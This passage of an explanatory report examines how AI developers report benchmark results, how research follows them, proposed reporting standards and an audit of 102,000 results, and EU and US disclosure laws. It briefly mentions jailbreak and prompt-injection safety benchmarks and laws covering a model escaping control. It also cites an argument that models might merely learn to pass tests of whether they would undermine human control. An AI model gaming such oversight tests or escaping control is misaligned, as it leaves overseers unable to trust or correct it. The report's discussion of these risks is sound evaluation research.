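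Barres and Barton work at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with human experts for training and testing models and could benefit from more demand for workplace tests. The paper discloses that Barres also led the work on τ²-bench, one of its examples. The counts look reasonably safe from bias. A language model did the labelling and had to support each label with a quotation, and a second run on 40 benchmarks matched 94% of the original labels for what a benchmark claims to include. However, the researchers wrote the definitions and revised them after reading early results.

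They also point out that organisational benchmarks exist but are rarely prominent, though by their own figures the same is true of nearly all benchmarks. Of the 6,181 benchmark papers they found at the conferences, 582 were about organisations or based on games, which have features in common with organisations, such as rivals with conflicting interests. Among these, 42 (7%) were recognised papers, compared with 279 (5%) of the other 5,599. Conference reviewers therefore don't seem to be overlooking these benchmarks. The shortage is more likely to be because researchers build so few of them.

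Organisational content appears in only one of the 49 prominent benchmarks from before 2023, but in 42 of the 129 (33%) from 2026. All three explanations are compatible with this rise. Researchers may have copied developers who were starting to sell agents, or developers may have drawn on a growing supply of suitable tests. Both may also have waited until models were good enough for such tests to be worth running. WebArena, which tests models on website tasks, dates from 2023, two years before tests of agents became noticeably more common in launch posts. That counts somewhat against the idea that developers started the trend, though it is little evidence of who kept it going.

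### What researchers study in AI safety

Safety research gives the clearest sign that researchers don't study only what developers report. For example, researchers still publish evaluations of bias, although developers report very little about it.

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, looked for features of safety benchmarks that are associated with more citations. They identified 31 benchmarks from November 2022 to November 2024 that tested for jailbreaks, prompt injection or hallucination. They mainly used citations per day, to avoid favouring older papers, and excluded self-citations. They also spent more than 220 hours trying to run the benchmarks' code.

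Citations per day were most closely linked to the reputation of the most prominent author, with a correlation of 0.71 with that author's h-index (the largest number h for which an author has h papers with at least h citations each). Benchmarks with code that worked immediately also got significantly more citations than those with no available code (p = 0.005). Well-written code made no detectable difference, and neither did having an author from industry (p = 0.83).

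Prominent researchers may build better benchmarks, or people may notice their work more regardless of quality, and the study can't separate the two explanations. The result for industry authors is weak evidence that researchers don't look to companies for guidance, because a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed with only 31 benchmarks, and having an author from a company is different from appearing in a developer's report. Chu and colleagues didn't test whether benchmarks that appear in such reports get more citations, and a correlation alone wouldn't show whether the report or the citations came first.

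Researchers' safety benchmarks are quite similar to one another. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 (81%) test for known risks in predetermined ways, such as with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of anticipated risks. Five deal with problems well known elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety risks, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, and only two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

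Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. Pass/fail rates also ignore how often people make each kind of request, so the researchers propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

This can change which problem looks bigger. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 19.4% of test requests about violence and extremism, and 15.2% of those for sexual content. But sexual content made up 5.93% of real queries in the researchers' data and violence 0.79%. By the formula, the model would answer a harmful sexual request in about 0.9% of all queries and a violent one in about 0.15%. (The paper's own table has the larger figure for violence, but this is an arithmetic error.)

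Developers' reporting habits may have encouraged the pass/fail format, since a single percentage fits easily into a comparison table. But a fixed list of prompts with a pass rate also takes little work to build and is easy for others to rerun, so researchers could have chosen it without thinking about launch posts. Yu and colleagues reviewed only the benchmarks, so their figures can't show whether developers prefer this format more than researchers do.

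People who make safety benchmarks may not know whether developers use them. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark makers, four in industry and one at a university, between November 2025 and January 2026. One participant had published a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but wasn't sure whether any model developers had adopted it. The industry participants mostly relied on internal evaluations, including deliberate attacks, user logs and user feedback, rather than published benchmarks.

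Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it. Another had planned to, but lost the incentive because there was so little sign that anyone was using the benchmark. This suggests that developers' reports may affect which benchmarks researchers maintain more than which ones they start. If a developer mentioned a benchmark in a system card, its makers would at least know that it was in use.

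Li and colleagues acknowledge that five people are far too few to represent the field, and they recruited most of them through their own contacts or social media. The five had made benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. Makers of cybersecurity benchmarks, which developers report more often, might have had a very different experience.

### How reporting could steer research

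Peer review is probably the most direct way for developers' reporting to influence what researchers study. According to Dehghani and colleagues, reviewers often complain that a paper hasn't tested its method on a particular dataset. Researchers who expect this complaint add the popular dataset in advance. The next reviewer then sees more papers using it and regards it as standard. A launch post could start this cycle by making a benchmark familiar to reviewers.

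The cycle can also keep a bad test in use. Researchers came to see SNLI, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, as practically mandatory. Others later found that a program could often get the right answer from only one of the two sentences. These accounts of peer review come from the researchers' own experience, not from a count of reviews. Some conferences publish their reviews, so researchers could count how often reviewers ask for a benchmark before and after a developer reports it.

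Developers' tables also give researchers baselines, existing scores to compare with their own results, so they don't have to pay to run each older model. Researchers already reuse much of what others make available. Dehghani and colleagues noted that most papers building on Vision Transformer, an image model, start with its published weights and follow the original setup. Chu and colleagues found a link between working code and citations, which also suggests that convenience matters. But a copied score is a fair baseline only if the researcher can reproduce the developer's evaluation setup, which is often difficult for a closed model.

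Reported benchmarks can also affect research through training. Barres and colleagues point out that once a property is measurable, developers can "hill-climb" on it, making repeated changes that raise the score. Suppose several developers train their models to fix bugs because every launch post reports a benchmark for it. The models get better at programming, which gives researchers more interesting behaviour to study there than in a subject that developers have neglected. The choice of benchmark would have helped create the new ability, even though developers and researchers would both appear to be simply responding to it.

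Funding has changed how the whole field measures progress at least once. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes how the US defence research agency DARPA responded to years of unfulfilled promises from AI researchers. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. In the late 1980s, DARPA began to organise research around specific problems with public training data and unseen test data, and it had the money and authority to make this the norm. Beating the best existing score later became the main way to justify a new method.

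A launch post does not give a developer the power DARPA had to decide who got paid. A developer has comparable influence only where it funds the research, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, or where other funders define progress by the benchmarks in launch posts.

### A test of cause and effect

None of these studies shows that developers' reports caused a change in research. To show that, researchers would have to track benchmarks before and after they first appear in a major launch:

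1. Record when each benchmark first appeared in a launch post. Baack and colleagues' dataset has the dates for 2025, and the 267 launch posts, cards and reports that Barres and colleagues examined could extend the record back to January 2023.
2. Count the papers that ran the benchmark each month, leaving out papers that only cite it and those by developers' own staff.
3. Match each benchmark with others of similar age, subject and recent growth that no developer had reported by that date.
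4. Compare how much the use of each group grew.

The estimated effect would be:

effect = (papers after / papers before, reported) ÷ (papers after / papers before, matched)

Suppose research use of the reported benchmarks rises from 10 papers a month to 30, while use of the matched ones rises from 10 to 18. Without the launch, use of the reported benchmarks would probably also have risen to 18, so the launch's estimated effect is the increase from 18 to 30, or about 67%.

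The months before the launch are just as important. If use of the reported benchmarks was already growing faster than use of the matched ones, developers were probably picking tests that were about to become popular. If use of both groups rose sharply at the same time, a new ability is the more likely cause. The study would also need to record when public rankings such as Epoch AI's added each benchmark, since researchers may have found it there instead. It should track papers for at least a year, because they take months to write.

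Such a study would probably miss a small effect. Suppose it had 100 reported benchmarks and 100 matched ones, and the change in the natural logarithm of monthly papers had a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The standard error of the difference would be √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.14. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 50% in monthly papers, but would usually miss an increase of 10% or 20%.

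OpenAI's retirement of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 offers a smaller test. If researchers follow developers, fewer papers should have used that benchmark afterwards, and more should have used SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended. But OpenAI also published strong evidence that many of the retired benchmark's tasks were faulty. Researchers might have switched because of that evidence even if OpenAI had kept reporting scores on the benchmark.

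A clear effect on which benchmarks researchers use wouldn't prove that they had changed what they study. Someone who starts using GPQA Diamond may have switched from another science test. The study should also count all papers on the same property, whichever benchmark they use. If that total stays the same, developers are influencing how researchers measure the property, but not whether they study it.

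A developer could provide much stronger evidence by running an experiment. It could run its model on 20 suitable benchmarks, pick ten at random for the main table of its launch post, and report the other ten in the system card so that nothing was hidden. Random selection would remove the worry that the developer had picked benchmarks that were already becoming popular, though several developers would have to do this over several launches to collect enough data.

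## Could a standard format make evaluation results comparable?

A standard format would help readers see why two scores differ, but it couldn't put results from different tests on one scale. It could, for example, show that one developer gave an attacker a single try and another allowed 100, but someone would still have to rerun one of the tests to compare the models.

Researchers proposed at least five such formats in 2025 and 2026. All five cover how to report a result but not which properties to test, so a developer could follow them perfectly without publishing anything about bias or privacy.

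### What developers would have to state

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), has the most demanding list of reporting requirements. It covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Audit Cards, proposed by Staufer and colleagues (2025), cover the conditions of an evaluation, such as the computing power and data the testers had and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. EvalCards, proposed by Dhar and colleagues (2025), link each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompting method and a metric.

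Two projects from 2026 rely on databases more than forms. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) defines a common file format for results and collects them in a public repository. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) combines that repository with descriptions of the benchmarks and presents both on a website. Evaluation Cards and EvalCards are separate projects, although Dhar is an author of both. Reuel also worked on Audit Cards and Every Eval Ever, so the five projects did not all reach the same conclusion independently.

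Suppose a developer claims that its model scored 72% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. These invented examples show what each format might add.

| Format | What a reader might learn |
|---|---|
| STREAM | A score below 60% would have ruled out a worrying level of skill, and the developer set that limit before the test |
| Audit Cards | The testers had limited computing power, and an outside group reviewed their work |
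| EvalCards | The 72% is accuracy on a named benchmark, with one worked example in the prompt |
| Every Eval Ever | The developer ran the test itself, and higher scores mean more correct answers |
| Evaluation Cards | The 72% covers one part of the benchmark, and no other organisation has published a score |

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, how the test was built and marked, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with people, and the interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, because human graders and model graders need different descriptions. A developer also has to state which safeguards were on, how many runs it did and how uncertain the score is. McCaslin and colleagues count only what is in the model's own report, so a developer can't refer readers to another paper for any of this.

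One criterion covers which result would have changed the conclusion, information that Mowshowitz found missing from Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.2. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a developer that registers a threshold of 60%, the average score of science undergraduates. A lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it has the skill, because picking an answer from a list is easier than helping in a real laboratory. The developer would then need to test further.

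A benchmark's name alone can also mislead. OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, FutureHouse's test of laboratory protocols, so that o3 had to write its answers instead of choosing from a list. This made the test more realistic but also harder, so a reader who compared o3's score with an ordinary ProtocolQA score would underestimate the model. STREAM would require OpenAI to state the question type and scoring method.

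Every Eval Ever stores one record for each run of a test. The record includes who ran the test, their relationship to the model's developer, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings they used, and what the score means. It can also include every prompt and answer. Batzner and colleagues give the example of LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model with published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 from testers who used different evaluation software. The repository keeps both scores and lists the software used for each.

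Such records would have cleared up several of the disputes over launch posts. The format has a field for the number of samples, which would have shown that Grok 3 had 64 attempts and o3-mini had one. Another field records whether higher or lower scores are better. That would help with BBQ, because one public directory describes a higher bias score as better.

### Following one score back to its source

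Reuel and colleagues give the example "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", which sounds like a score on a whole mathematics benchmark. Evaluation Cards replaces this sentence with a path through five levels.

| Level | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Family | MATH | A group of related mathematics benchmarks |
| Composite | Artificial Analysis | The collection of benchmarks that supplied the score |
| Benchmark | MATH-500 | One particular set of 500 problems |
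| Split | Advanced maths | One part of that set |
| Metric | Accuracy | The share of answers that were correct |

So the claim is based on one part of MATH-500, in one company's collection. Readers who want to know how GPT-5 does on easier problems, or on the rest of the MATH family, would need another source.

The path is accurate only if its labels are, and the label for the split may be wrong here. A score of 0.994 is exactly 497 correct answers out of 500, so it could easily be for the whole of MATH-500. Elsewhere in the paper, Reuel and colleagues give Artificial Analysis's MATH-500 score for GPT-5 as 98.9%, which could be for the full set or for a different reasoning effort. The path's five levels don't include reasoning effort or any other part of the evaluation setup, which the database records separately, if at all. A third score, 84.7% from the site LLM Stats, is so much lower that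 a difference between parts of the benchmark isn't the obvious explanation.

The same structure distinguishes averages from individual scores. A record for GPT-4o from HELM Capabilities, a suite of five benchmarks from Stanford, contains a score of 0.713 on MMLU-Pro and a mean of 0.634 across the suite. Evaluation Cards groups the MMLU-Pro score with other organisations' MMLU-Pro scores and marks the mean as a summary, so that readers don't mistake it for a score on a sixth benchmark.

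### An audit of 102,000 results

Reuel and colleagues used Evaluation Cards to examine about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, as of June 4, 2026. They found that most results lacked basic information and that there was nothing to check them against.

| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that lack at least one field needed to rerun the test | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
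| Scores from only one party | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Differences between organisations above the 5% threshold | 51.9% | 181 groups with scores from several organisations |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% | 635 benchmarks |

The fields needed to rerun most tests are the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. Tests of agents also need a plan and a set of limits, which no entry had. Results for well-known models are reported little more completely than those for obscure ones. Of the 213 results for GPT-5, 202 lack the temperature, the maximum answer length or both.

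A field missing from the database may still appear in the original source. Every Eval Ever accepts partial records because a strict format would exclude most existing results. If someone copies a score from a developer's table but not the temperature from an appendix, the audit counts the temperature as missing.

This could explain the audit's worst result for developers. Across the 180 model-benchmark pairs for which the database has both developer and third-party results, third parties' entries contain an average of 16.6% of the basic fields, compared with 0.0% for developers' entries. Third parties can upload logs from their testing software, which record the settings automatically, while developers' scores probably come mostly from published documents. A figure of exactly zero seems more likely to result from how people collected the data than from developers choosing to publish no settings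 for any of the 180 pairs.

The remaining 3.5% could also be an overestimate of the share of results that an outsider could rerun, because repeating most tests requires the prompt, the tools and the reasoning budget as well as the temperature and maximum length. The true share might therefore be higher or lower.

The 10.7% documentation score mostly reflects how few benchmarks have descriptions in the database. Reuel and colleagues look for 28 fields, many of which come from automatically written descriptions called Auto-BenchmarkCards. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one, so the median benchmark does not, and it would score 10.7% with three fields filled. Benchmarks with descriptions can score much higher. MMLU-Pro has 26 of the 28 fields, and the 64 benchmarks in GPT-5's profile that have descriptions average 93%. Many of the 424 benchmarks without one may have good papers that nobody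 has processed yet.

### How often do organisations disagree?

The 98.2% figure gives an obscure model on an obscure benchmark the same weight as GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro. Popular tests have much better coverage. For MMLU-Pro, 166 of 401 models (41%) have scores from at least two organisations. The figure also omits results that nobody has contributed to the repository, so the true share with a second source must be somewhat higher.

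The audit treats two different measures of disagreement as equivalent. Scores differ by more than the threshold in 51.9% of the 181 groups, but in only 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs that more than one party had reported. There are about 900 such pairs (1.8% of 49,865), so 7.2% is about 65 pairs. The 181 groups can belong to at most 181 pairs, so at least 700 pairs apparently have no shared metric to compare. The 7.2% figure is far too low because it counts those pairs as agreeing. Among pairs that can be compared, at least 36% (65 of 181) contain a disagreement.

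That doesn't mean that a third or more of published scores are wrong. Epoch AI's reruns of GPQA Diamond agreed closely with developers' figures, but Epoch AI was trying to check the same models on the same questions, whereas the groups in the audit can include quite different setups. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance or the size of the test. On AIME 2025, which has 30 questions, two more correct answers raise the score by 6.7 percentage points. A gap that large would be hard to attribute to chance on a test with thousands of questions.

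Some scores may disagree because they belong to different models with the same name. The audit lists two MMLU-Pro scores for Llama 3.2: 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so these scores could well come from two different models.

Reuel and colleagues tested how well their software recognises different names for the same model, metric or benchmark, using 200 examples of each. It was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If those errors were independent, the software would get all three names right in about 66% of entries (0.983 × 0.867 × 0.774). Accuracy is probably higher for common names, but it could be lower on new data because the team developed its rules on the same collection. Merging two benchmarks by mistake creates false disagreements, and splitting one in two hides that several parties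 have reported it.

The audit also seems to cover only part of the repository. A month earlier, Batzner and colleagues counted more than 200,000 results there, for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Merging duplicate names would reduce the number of models and benchmarks but not of results, so the audit either left out many records or counted them differently.

The figures on the project's website change as people add results, and contributors can propose new fields and new ways of calculating the warnings. A later fall in the 96.5% figure could therefore mean that developers had begun to publish their settings, that volunteers had filled in old records, or that the criteria had changed. To measure progress, someone would have to apply the June criteria to the same models and benchmarks again.

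### Have developers adopted any of these formats?

There is little sign that leading developers have adopted a standard format. McCaslin and colleagues took advice from 23 outside experts, some of them at leading AI companies, but this doesn't show that those companies use the format. Reuel and colleagues describe plans to connect Evaluation Cards with Hugging Face and contacts with government AI institutes in the US and UK, but they name no developer that publishes its own release results this way. The closest example is Writer, a smaller developer that has contributed to Every Eval Ever, but its sample record is a GPQA Diamond score for Kimi K2 Thinking, a different company's model.

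Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) gives recommendations, based on the company's experience, for designing, running and reporting safety evaluations. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, and of how severe the harm would be. The definition covers a model's response to someone who wants instructions for self-harm, and to someone who innocently asks about the right dose of a drug and could be hurt by a wrong answer.

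The definition excludes tests of specific capabilities, which STREAM covers, so a developer could follow both with little duplication. Anthropic also acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means only that the model did better on a set of tests that people designed.

Separate guidance linked to Anthropic's grants for research on wellbeing is more specific. Anthropic wants researchers to check automatic graders against human experts, report how often they agree, and consider grading with a different language model from the ones they test. STREAM has a very similar criterion on graders. Anthropic also wants researchers to state how simulated users may differ from real ones.

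Some outside evaluators already disclose much of what Audit Cards are meant to record, without using the form. Jurkovic and colleagues opened their review of Anthropic's risk report by stating what evidence they had seen and what control Anthropic had over publication. They added that METR had made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, mainly to wording but also to improve a method. Readers can use these disclosures to judge the review's independence, but they can compare it with a review of another developer only if the other reviewer discloses the same things.

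McCaslin and colleagues think the most successful reporting standard in machine learning may be the reproducibility checklist that the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2019. A conference can require everyone who submits a paper to complete a checklist, but AI developers publish system cards without needing an editor's approval, so they will use an outside format only if they want to, unless the law requires it.

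### What would it cost?

McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the work that STREAM requires. They included only information that a careful evaluator should already have, found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria, and wrote a three-page template. Outside testers can fill in the parts they know best. The researchers argue that a clear checklist might even save time for safety teams working under commercial deadlines.

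That is plausible for the writers, but readers would have more to read. For a test with one kind of grader and a human baseline, 18 of STREAM's criteria apply to the test and five more can apply once to the whole report. A developer with ten such tests would need 185 answers (10 × 18 + 5). At 40 words each, they would total 7,400 words on chemical and biological risks alone, about a quarter of the length of the GPT-6 Astra card. The rule that everything must be in one document makes this worse.

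A database avoids most of the problem, because readers can look up a setting when they need it. Batzner and colleagues provide converters that turn the logs of three popular testing programs into standard records. A developer with its own private software would have to write a converter, but only once. Evaluation Cards has a plain-language summary for policymakers and a detailed view for researchers. The best arrangement may be a short written report that explains the reasoning and a data file that lists the settings.

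### What if the details are dangerous?

STREAM lets developers withhold dangerous details. A developer can black out most of a sample question about a pathogen and still show how complex the task is. Developers can also leave out sensitive information entirely if they state in the report that they have shared it with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body.

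By October 2026, Anthropic had outside evaluators who could fill this role, including METR and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess. Four of STREAM's eight authors worked at METR or SecureBio when they wrote it, so their employers could gain work from a standard that relies on outside evaluators. But these authors also know better than most people which details are dangerous to publish.

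The exception is wide because it covers proprietary methods as well as security risks, and developers largely decide when to use it. Requiring a statement from a named outsider limits abuse, because a developer can't keep something secret on its word alone.

Statements from outside evaluators are better at building trust than at making results comparable. If METR vouches for one developer's secret test and SecureBio for another's, the public may reasonably believe that both tests were sound, but it still won't know whether they were equally hard, because only an evaluator that had seen both could judge that.

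### Could developers fill in the form without improving the tests?

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can satisfy the STREAM standard with a badly flawed evaluation, as long as it describes the flaws clearly enough for others to find them. They warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

The format discourages empty answers mainly through narrow questions. A developer could answer "How did you develop the test?" with generalities, but that is harder when the question is whether someone independent reviewed the answer key. Five people also scored two real model reports using a late draft, and the criteria that had caused trouble were then clarified.

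Even complete answers can leave the most important gap open, between what a test measured and what people conclude from it. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Batalis, a biochemist writing with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that a valid result may not support the broader claim people draw from it. For example, a model's ability to spot errors that testers have added to a published laboratory protocol isn't direct evidence that it could help someone work out why a real experiment had failed. Similarly, many people who couldn't name the capital of Laos unprompted would pick Vientiane from a list with London, Paris and Rome.

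STREAM partly covers this because it requires developers to explain why a test is a suitable measure of the threat and to note any major limitations. Someone who knows the subject still has to judge the explanation, though a good form would make that easier. Batalis doesn't see any of this as a reason to distrust evaluations.

Designers of standard formats disagree about whether to grade reports. STREAM awards one point for each criterion a report satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Evaluation Cards calculates how complete the documentation is but gives no grades and sets no pass mark, because Reuel and colleagues worry about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents thorough paperwork as evidence of a good evaluation. They accept that they can't fully prevent this.

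Scores would put more pressure on developers, but they would also be easy to advertise. A developer could announce a 95% STREAM score in a launch post, and many readers would think the model was 95% safe. Publishing the unmet criteria without a total score would keep most of the pressure and be much harder to misuse.

### Would a fixed list narrow attention further?

Any list of required fields draws attention to what is on it. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that theirs comes from research that concentrates on English and on the largest models, and that a successful format could crowd out other ways of documenting tests. They respond with open governance, in which anyone can propose new fields or competing definitions, but concede that this is only a partial solution because people tend to stay with the format others already use. Evaluation Cards still have no structured field for contamination,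 one of the best-known threats to a benchmark's validity, though Reuel and colleagues plan to add one.

STREAM's first version deliberately covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues don't consider it sufficient for controlled trials with people or for red-teaming. If critics fault developers for gaps in their benchmark reports but have no standard for trials, a developer might prefer to run trials and describe them loosely. Extending the standard to trials would fix that. The researchers offer some preliminary guidance on trials and expect to revise STREAM as methods improve.

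A standard for which properties to test would narrow attention much more than a reporting format would, because developers would have a reason to train their models for the listed tests. It would also go out of date whenever a test became saturated. But it could fill gaps that a reporting format can't. Even perfect documentation of the five responsible-AI results in Stanford HAI's comparison would leave the other 58 cells blank.

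CONSORT, the medical standard that McCaslin and colleagues cite as a model, sets out how researchers should report a clinical trial. Drug regulators separately decide which trials a company must run before it can sell a drug.

In the audit, only 0.8% of safety results come solely from developers, compared with 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues take this to mean that independent reporting is more common for safety. Another explanation is that developers publish so few results on shared safety benchmarks that outsiders supply nearly everything in the database, so the low figure may not mean that safety needs less help than other subjects.

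For some risks, it is too early to require a particular test. Cotra argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A compulsory test for this could officially pass models that had merely learned to do well on it. Energy use in training is a much better candidate for a reporting requirement, because developers can measure it and several already have.

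A rule could also name the properties and leave the choice of test to the developer. STREAM already has a similar rule on a small scale. A developer that doesn't compare its model with people must explain why and offer another point of comparison. If such a rule covered a whole release, a developer with no privacy results would have to state whether it had run no test, had run one and withheld the score, or considered the subject irrelevant. That would remove much of the guesswork about blank cells, though a developer could still reuse one vague explanation in every card.

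## What do laws and public commitments require developers to report?

The EU and California require developers of the most powerful models to assess severe risks and disclose some of what they find, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. None of the three requires a specific benchmark, so developers mostly choose their own tests. Some of the most detailed reports go only to officials.

| Instrument | Who it covers | What the public sees | Status in early December 2026 |
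|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Transparency chapter | Signatories with general-purpose models | Nothing required, though the code encourages publication | Underlying law in force since August 2025 |
| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | A summary of the risk report, in some cases | Underlying law in force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models, with extra duties for high-revenue companies | A report with each new model | In force since January 2026 |
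| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers as in California | Safety frameworks and other disclosures | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Anyone who runs automated benchmarks | Nothing required | Voluntary guidance, published as a draft |
| White House Accord | Six companies | No test results required | Voluntary, with first deadlines on December 31, 2026 |

### The EU's code of practice

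The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine them dates from a year later. In July 2025, the Commission published its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a recognised way for developers to comply. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must meet the Act's requirements another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

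Under the Transparency chapter, developers fill in a standard form about each model's design, size, training data and computing power. They give some of the answers to companies that build products on the model, and others only to officials who ask. The code encourages developers to consider publishing the answers but doesn't require it. Separately, the Act requires developers to publish a summary of the training data.

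The form also asks for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, which is the closest any of these laws and commitments comes to requiring a metric. Google didn't give this figure when it released its Gemini models, so European officials may be able to get numbers that customers and researchers can't.

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, with their test results and an explanation of why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The chapter mentions several methods, including benchmarks, red-teaming and trials with people, but developers choose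 the specific tests.

Signatories publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. A public system card could therefore contain much less than the report the AI Office receives on the same model, and readers wouldn't know what was missing.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's rules on systemic risk but not under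 SB 53.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. None of these items requires the developer to publish test scores.

SB 53 requires only large developers to add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under their own safety frameworks, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the risk summaries as part of every frontier developer's report. Each developer's framework sets the thresholds for judging the results.

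The law's definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model escaping the control of its developer or user

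Ordinary bias, privacy failures and energy use are outside this definition. So are most errors and hallucinations.

The legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the act's opening findings. But the act standardises only the subjects a report must cover, so two developers could both comply with summaries of completely different tests. In its analysis of the bill, the California State Assembly described this approach as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill the governor vetoed.

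SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A similar rule covers large developers' statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties. These rules would not cover the Chatbot Arena score that Meta advertised for a version of Llama 4 that nobody could download, because it wasn't a claim about catastrophic risk, though general advertising laws might apply.

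Developers can redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Large developers also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, but these summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

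A system card satisfies the law if it includes the required information, so developers do not have to write a separate document. This may also make a change in the law hard to detect in what they publish.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a revised version on March 27, 2026. She had objected that the first version would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments align the law with California's.

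New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It has the same two tiers of developers and places the heaviest duties on large ones, which must publish their safety frameworks and follow them. The law firm Davis Polk adds that developers will have to file disclosures and report safety incidents.

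New York could still require more detailed reporting later, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a section on rulemaking, a state agency's power to fill in a law's details.

The original RAISE bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors to check their compliance. California's policy working group also recommended audits, but neither state's final law requires them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. SB 53 only requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties.

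### Federal guidance and the White House Accord

The guidance that deals most directly with benchmark scores comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It published an initial draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three sets of practices: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The guidance is for technical staff at developers, at companies that use models, and at outside evaluators.

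These practices are voluntary, and NIST leaves the choice of benchmark to the evaluator. It hopes consistent methods will make results more valid, transparent and reproducible. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, which NIST acknowledges can't meet every objective. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers gave NIST their findings on the reliability of AI agents, a property that a single average score can easily hide.

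Official guidance from Singapore has similar limits. In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) published a best-practice document that doesn't cover red-teaming, tests of agents or the interpretation of results, though the institute notes that many of the practices also apply to agents. Results from red-teaming and agent tests are some of the hardest to compare between developers. Because the document leaves out interpretation, an evaluator could follow it carefully and still draw a conclusion that the test doesn't support.

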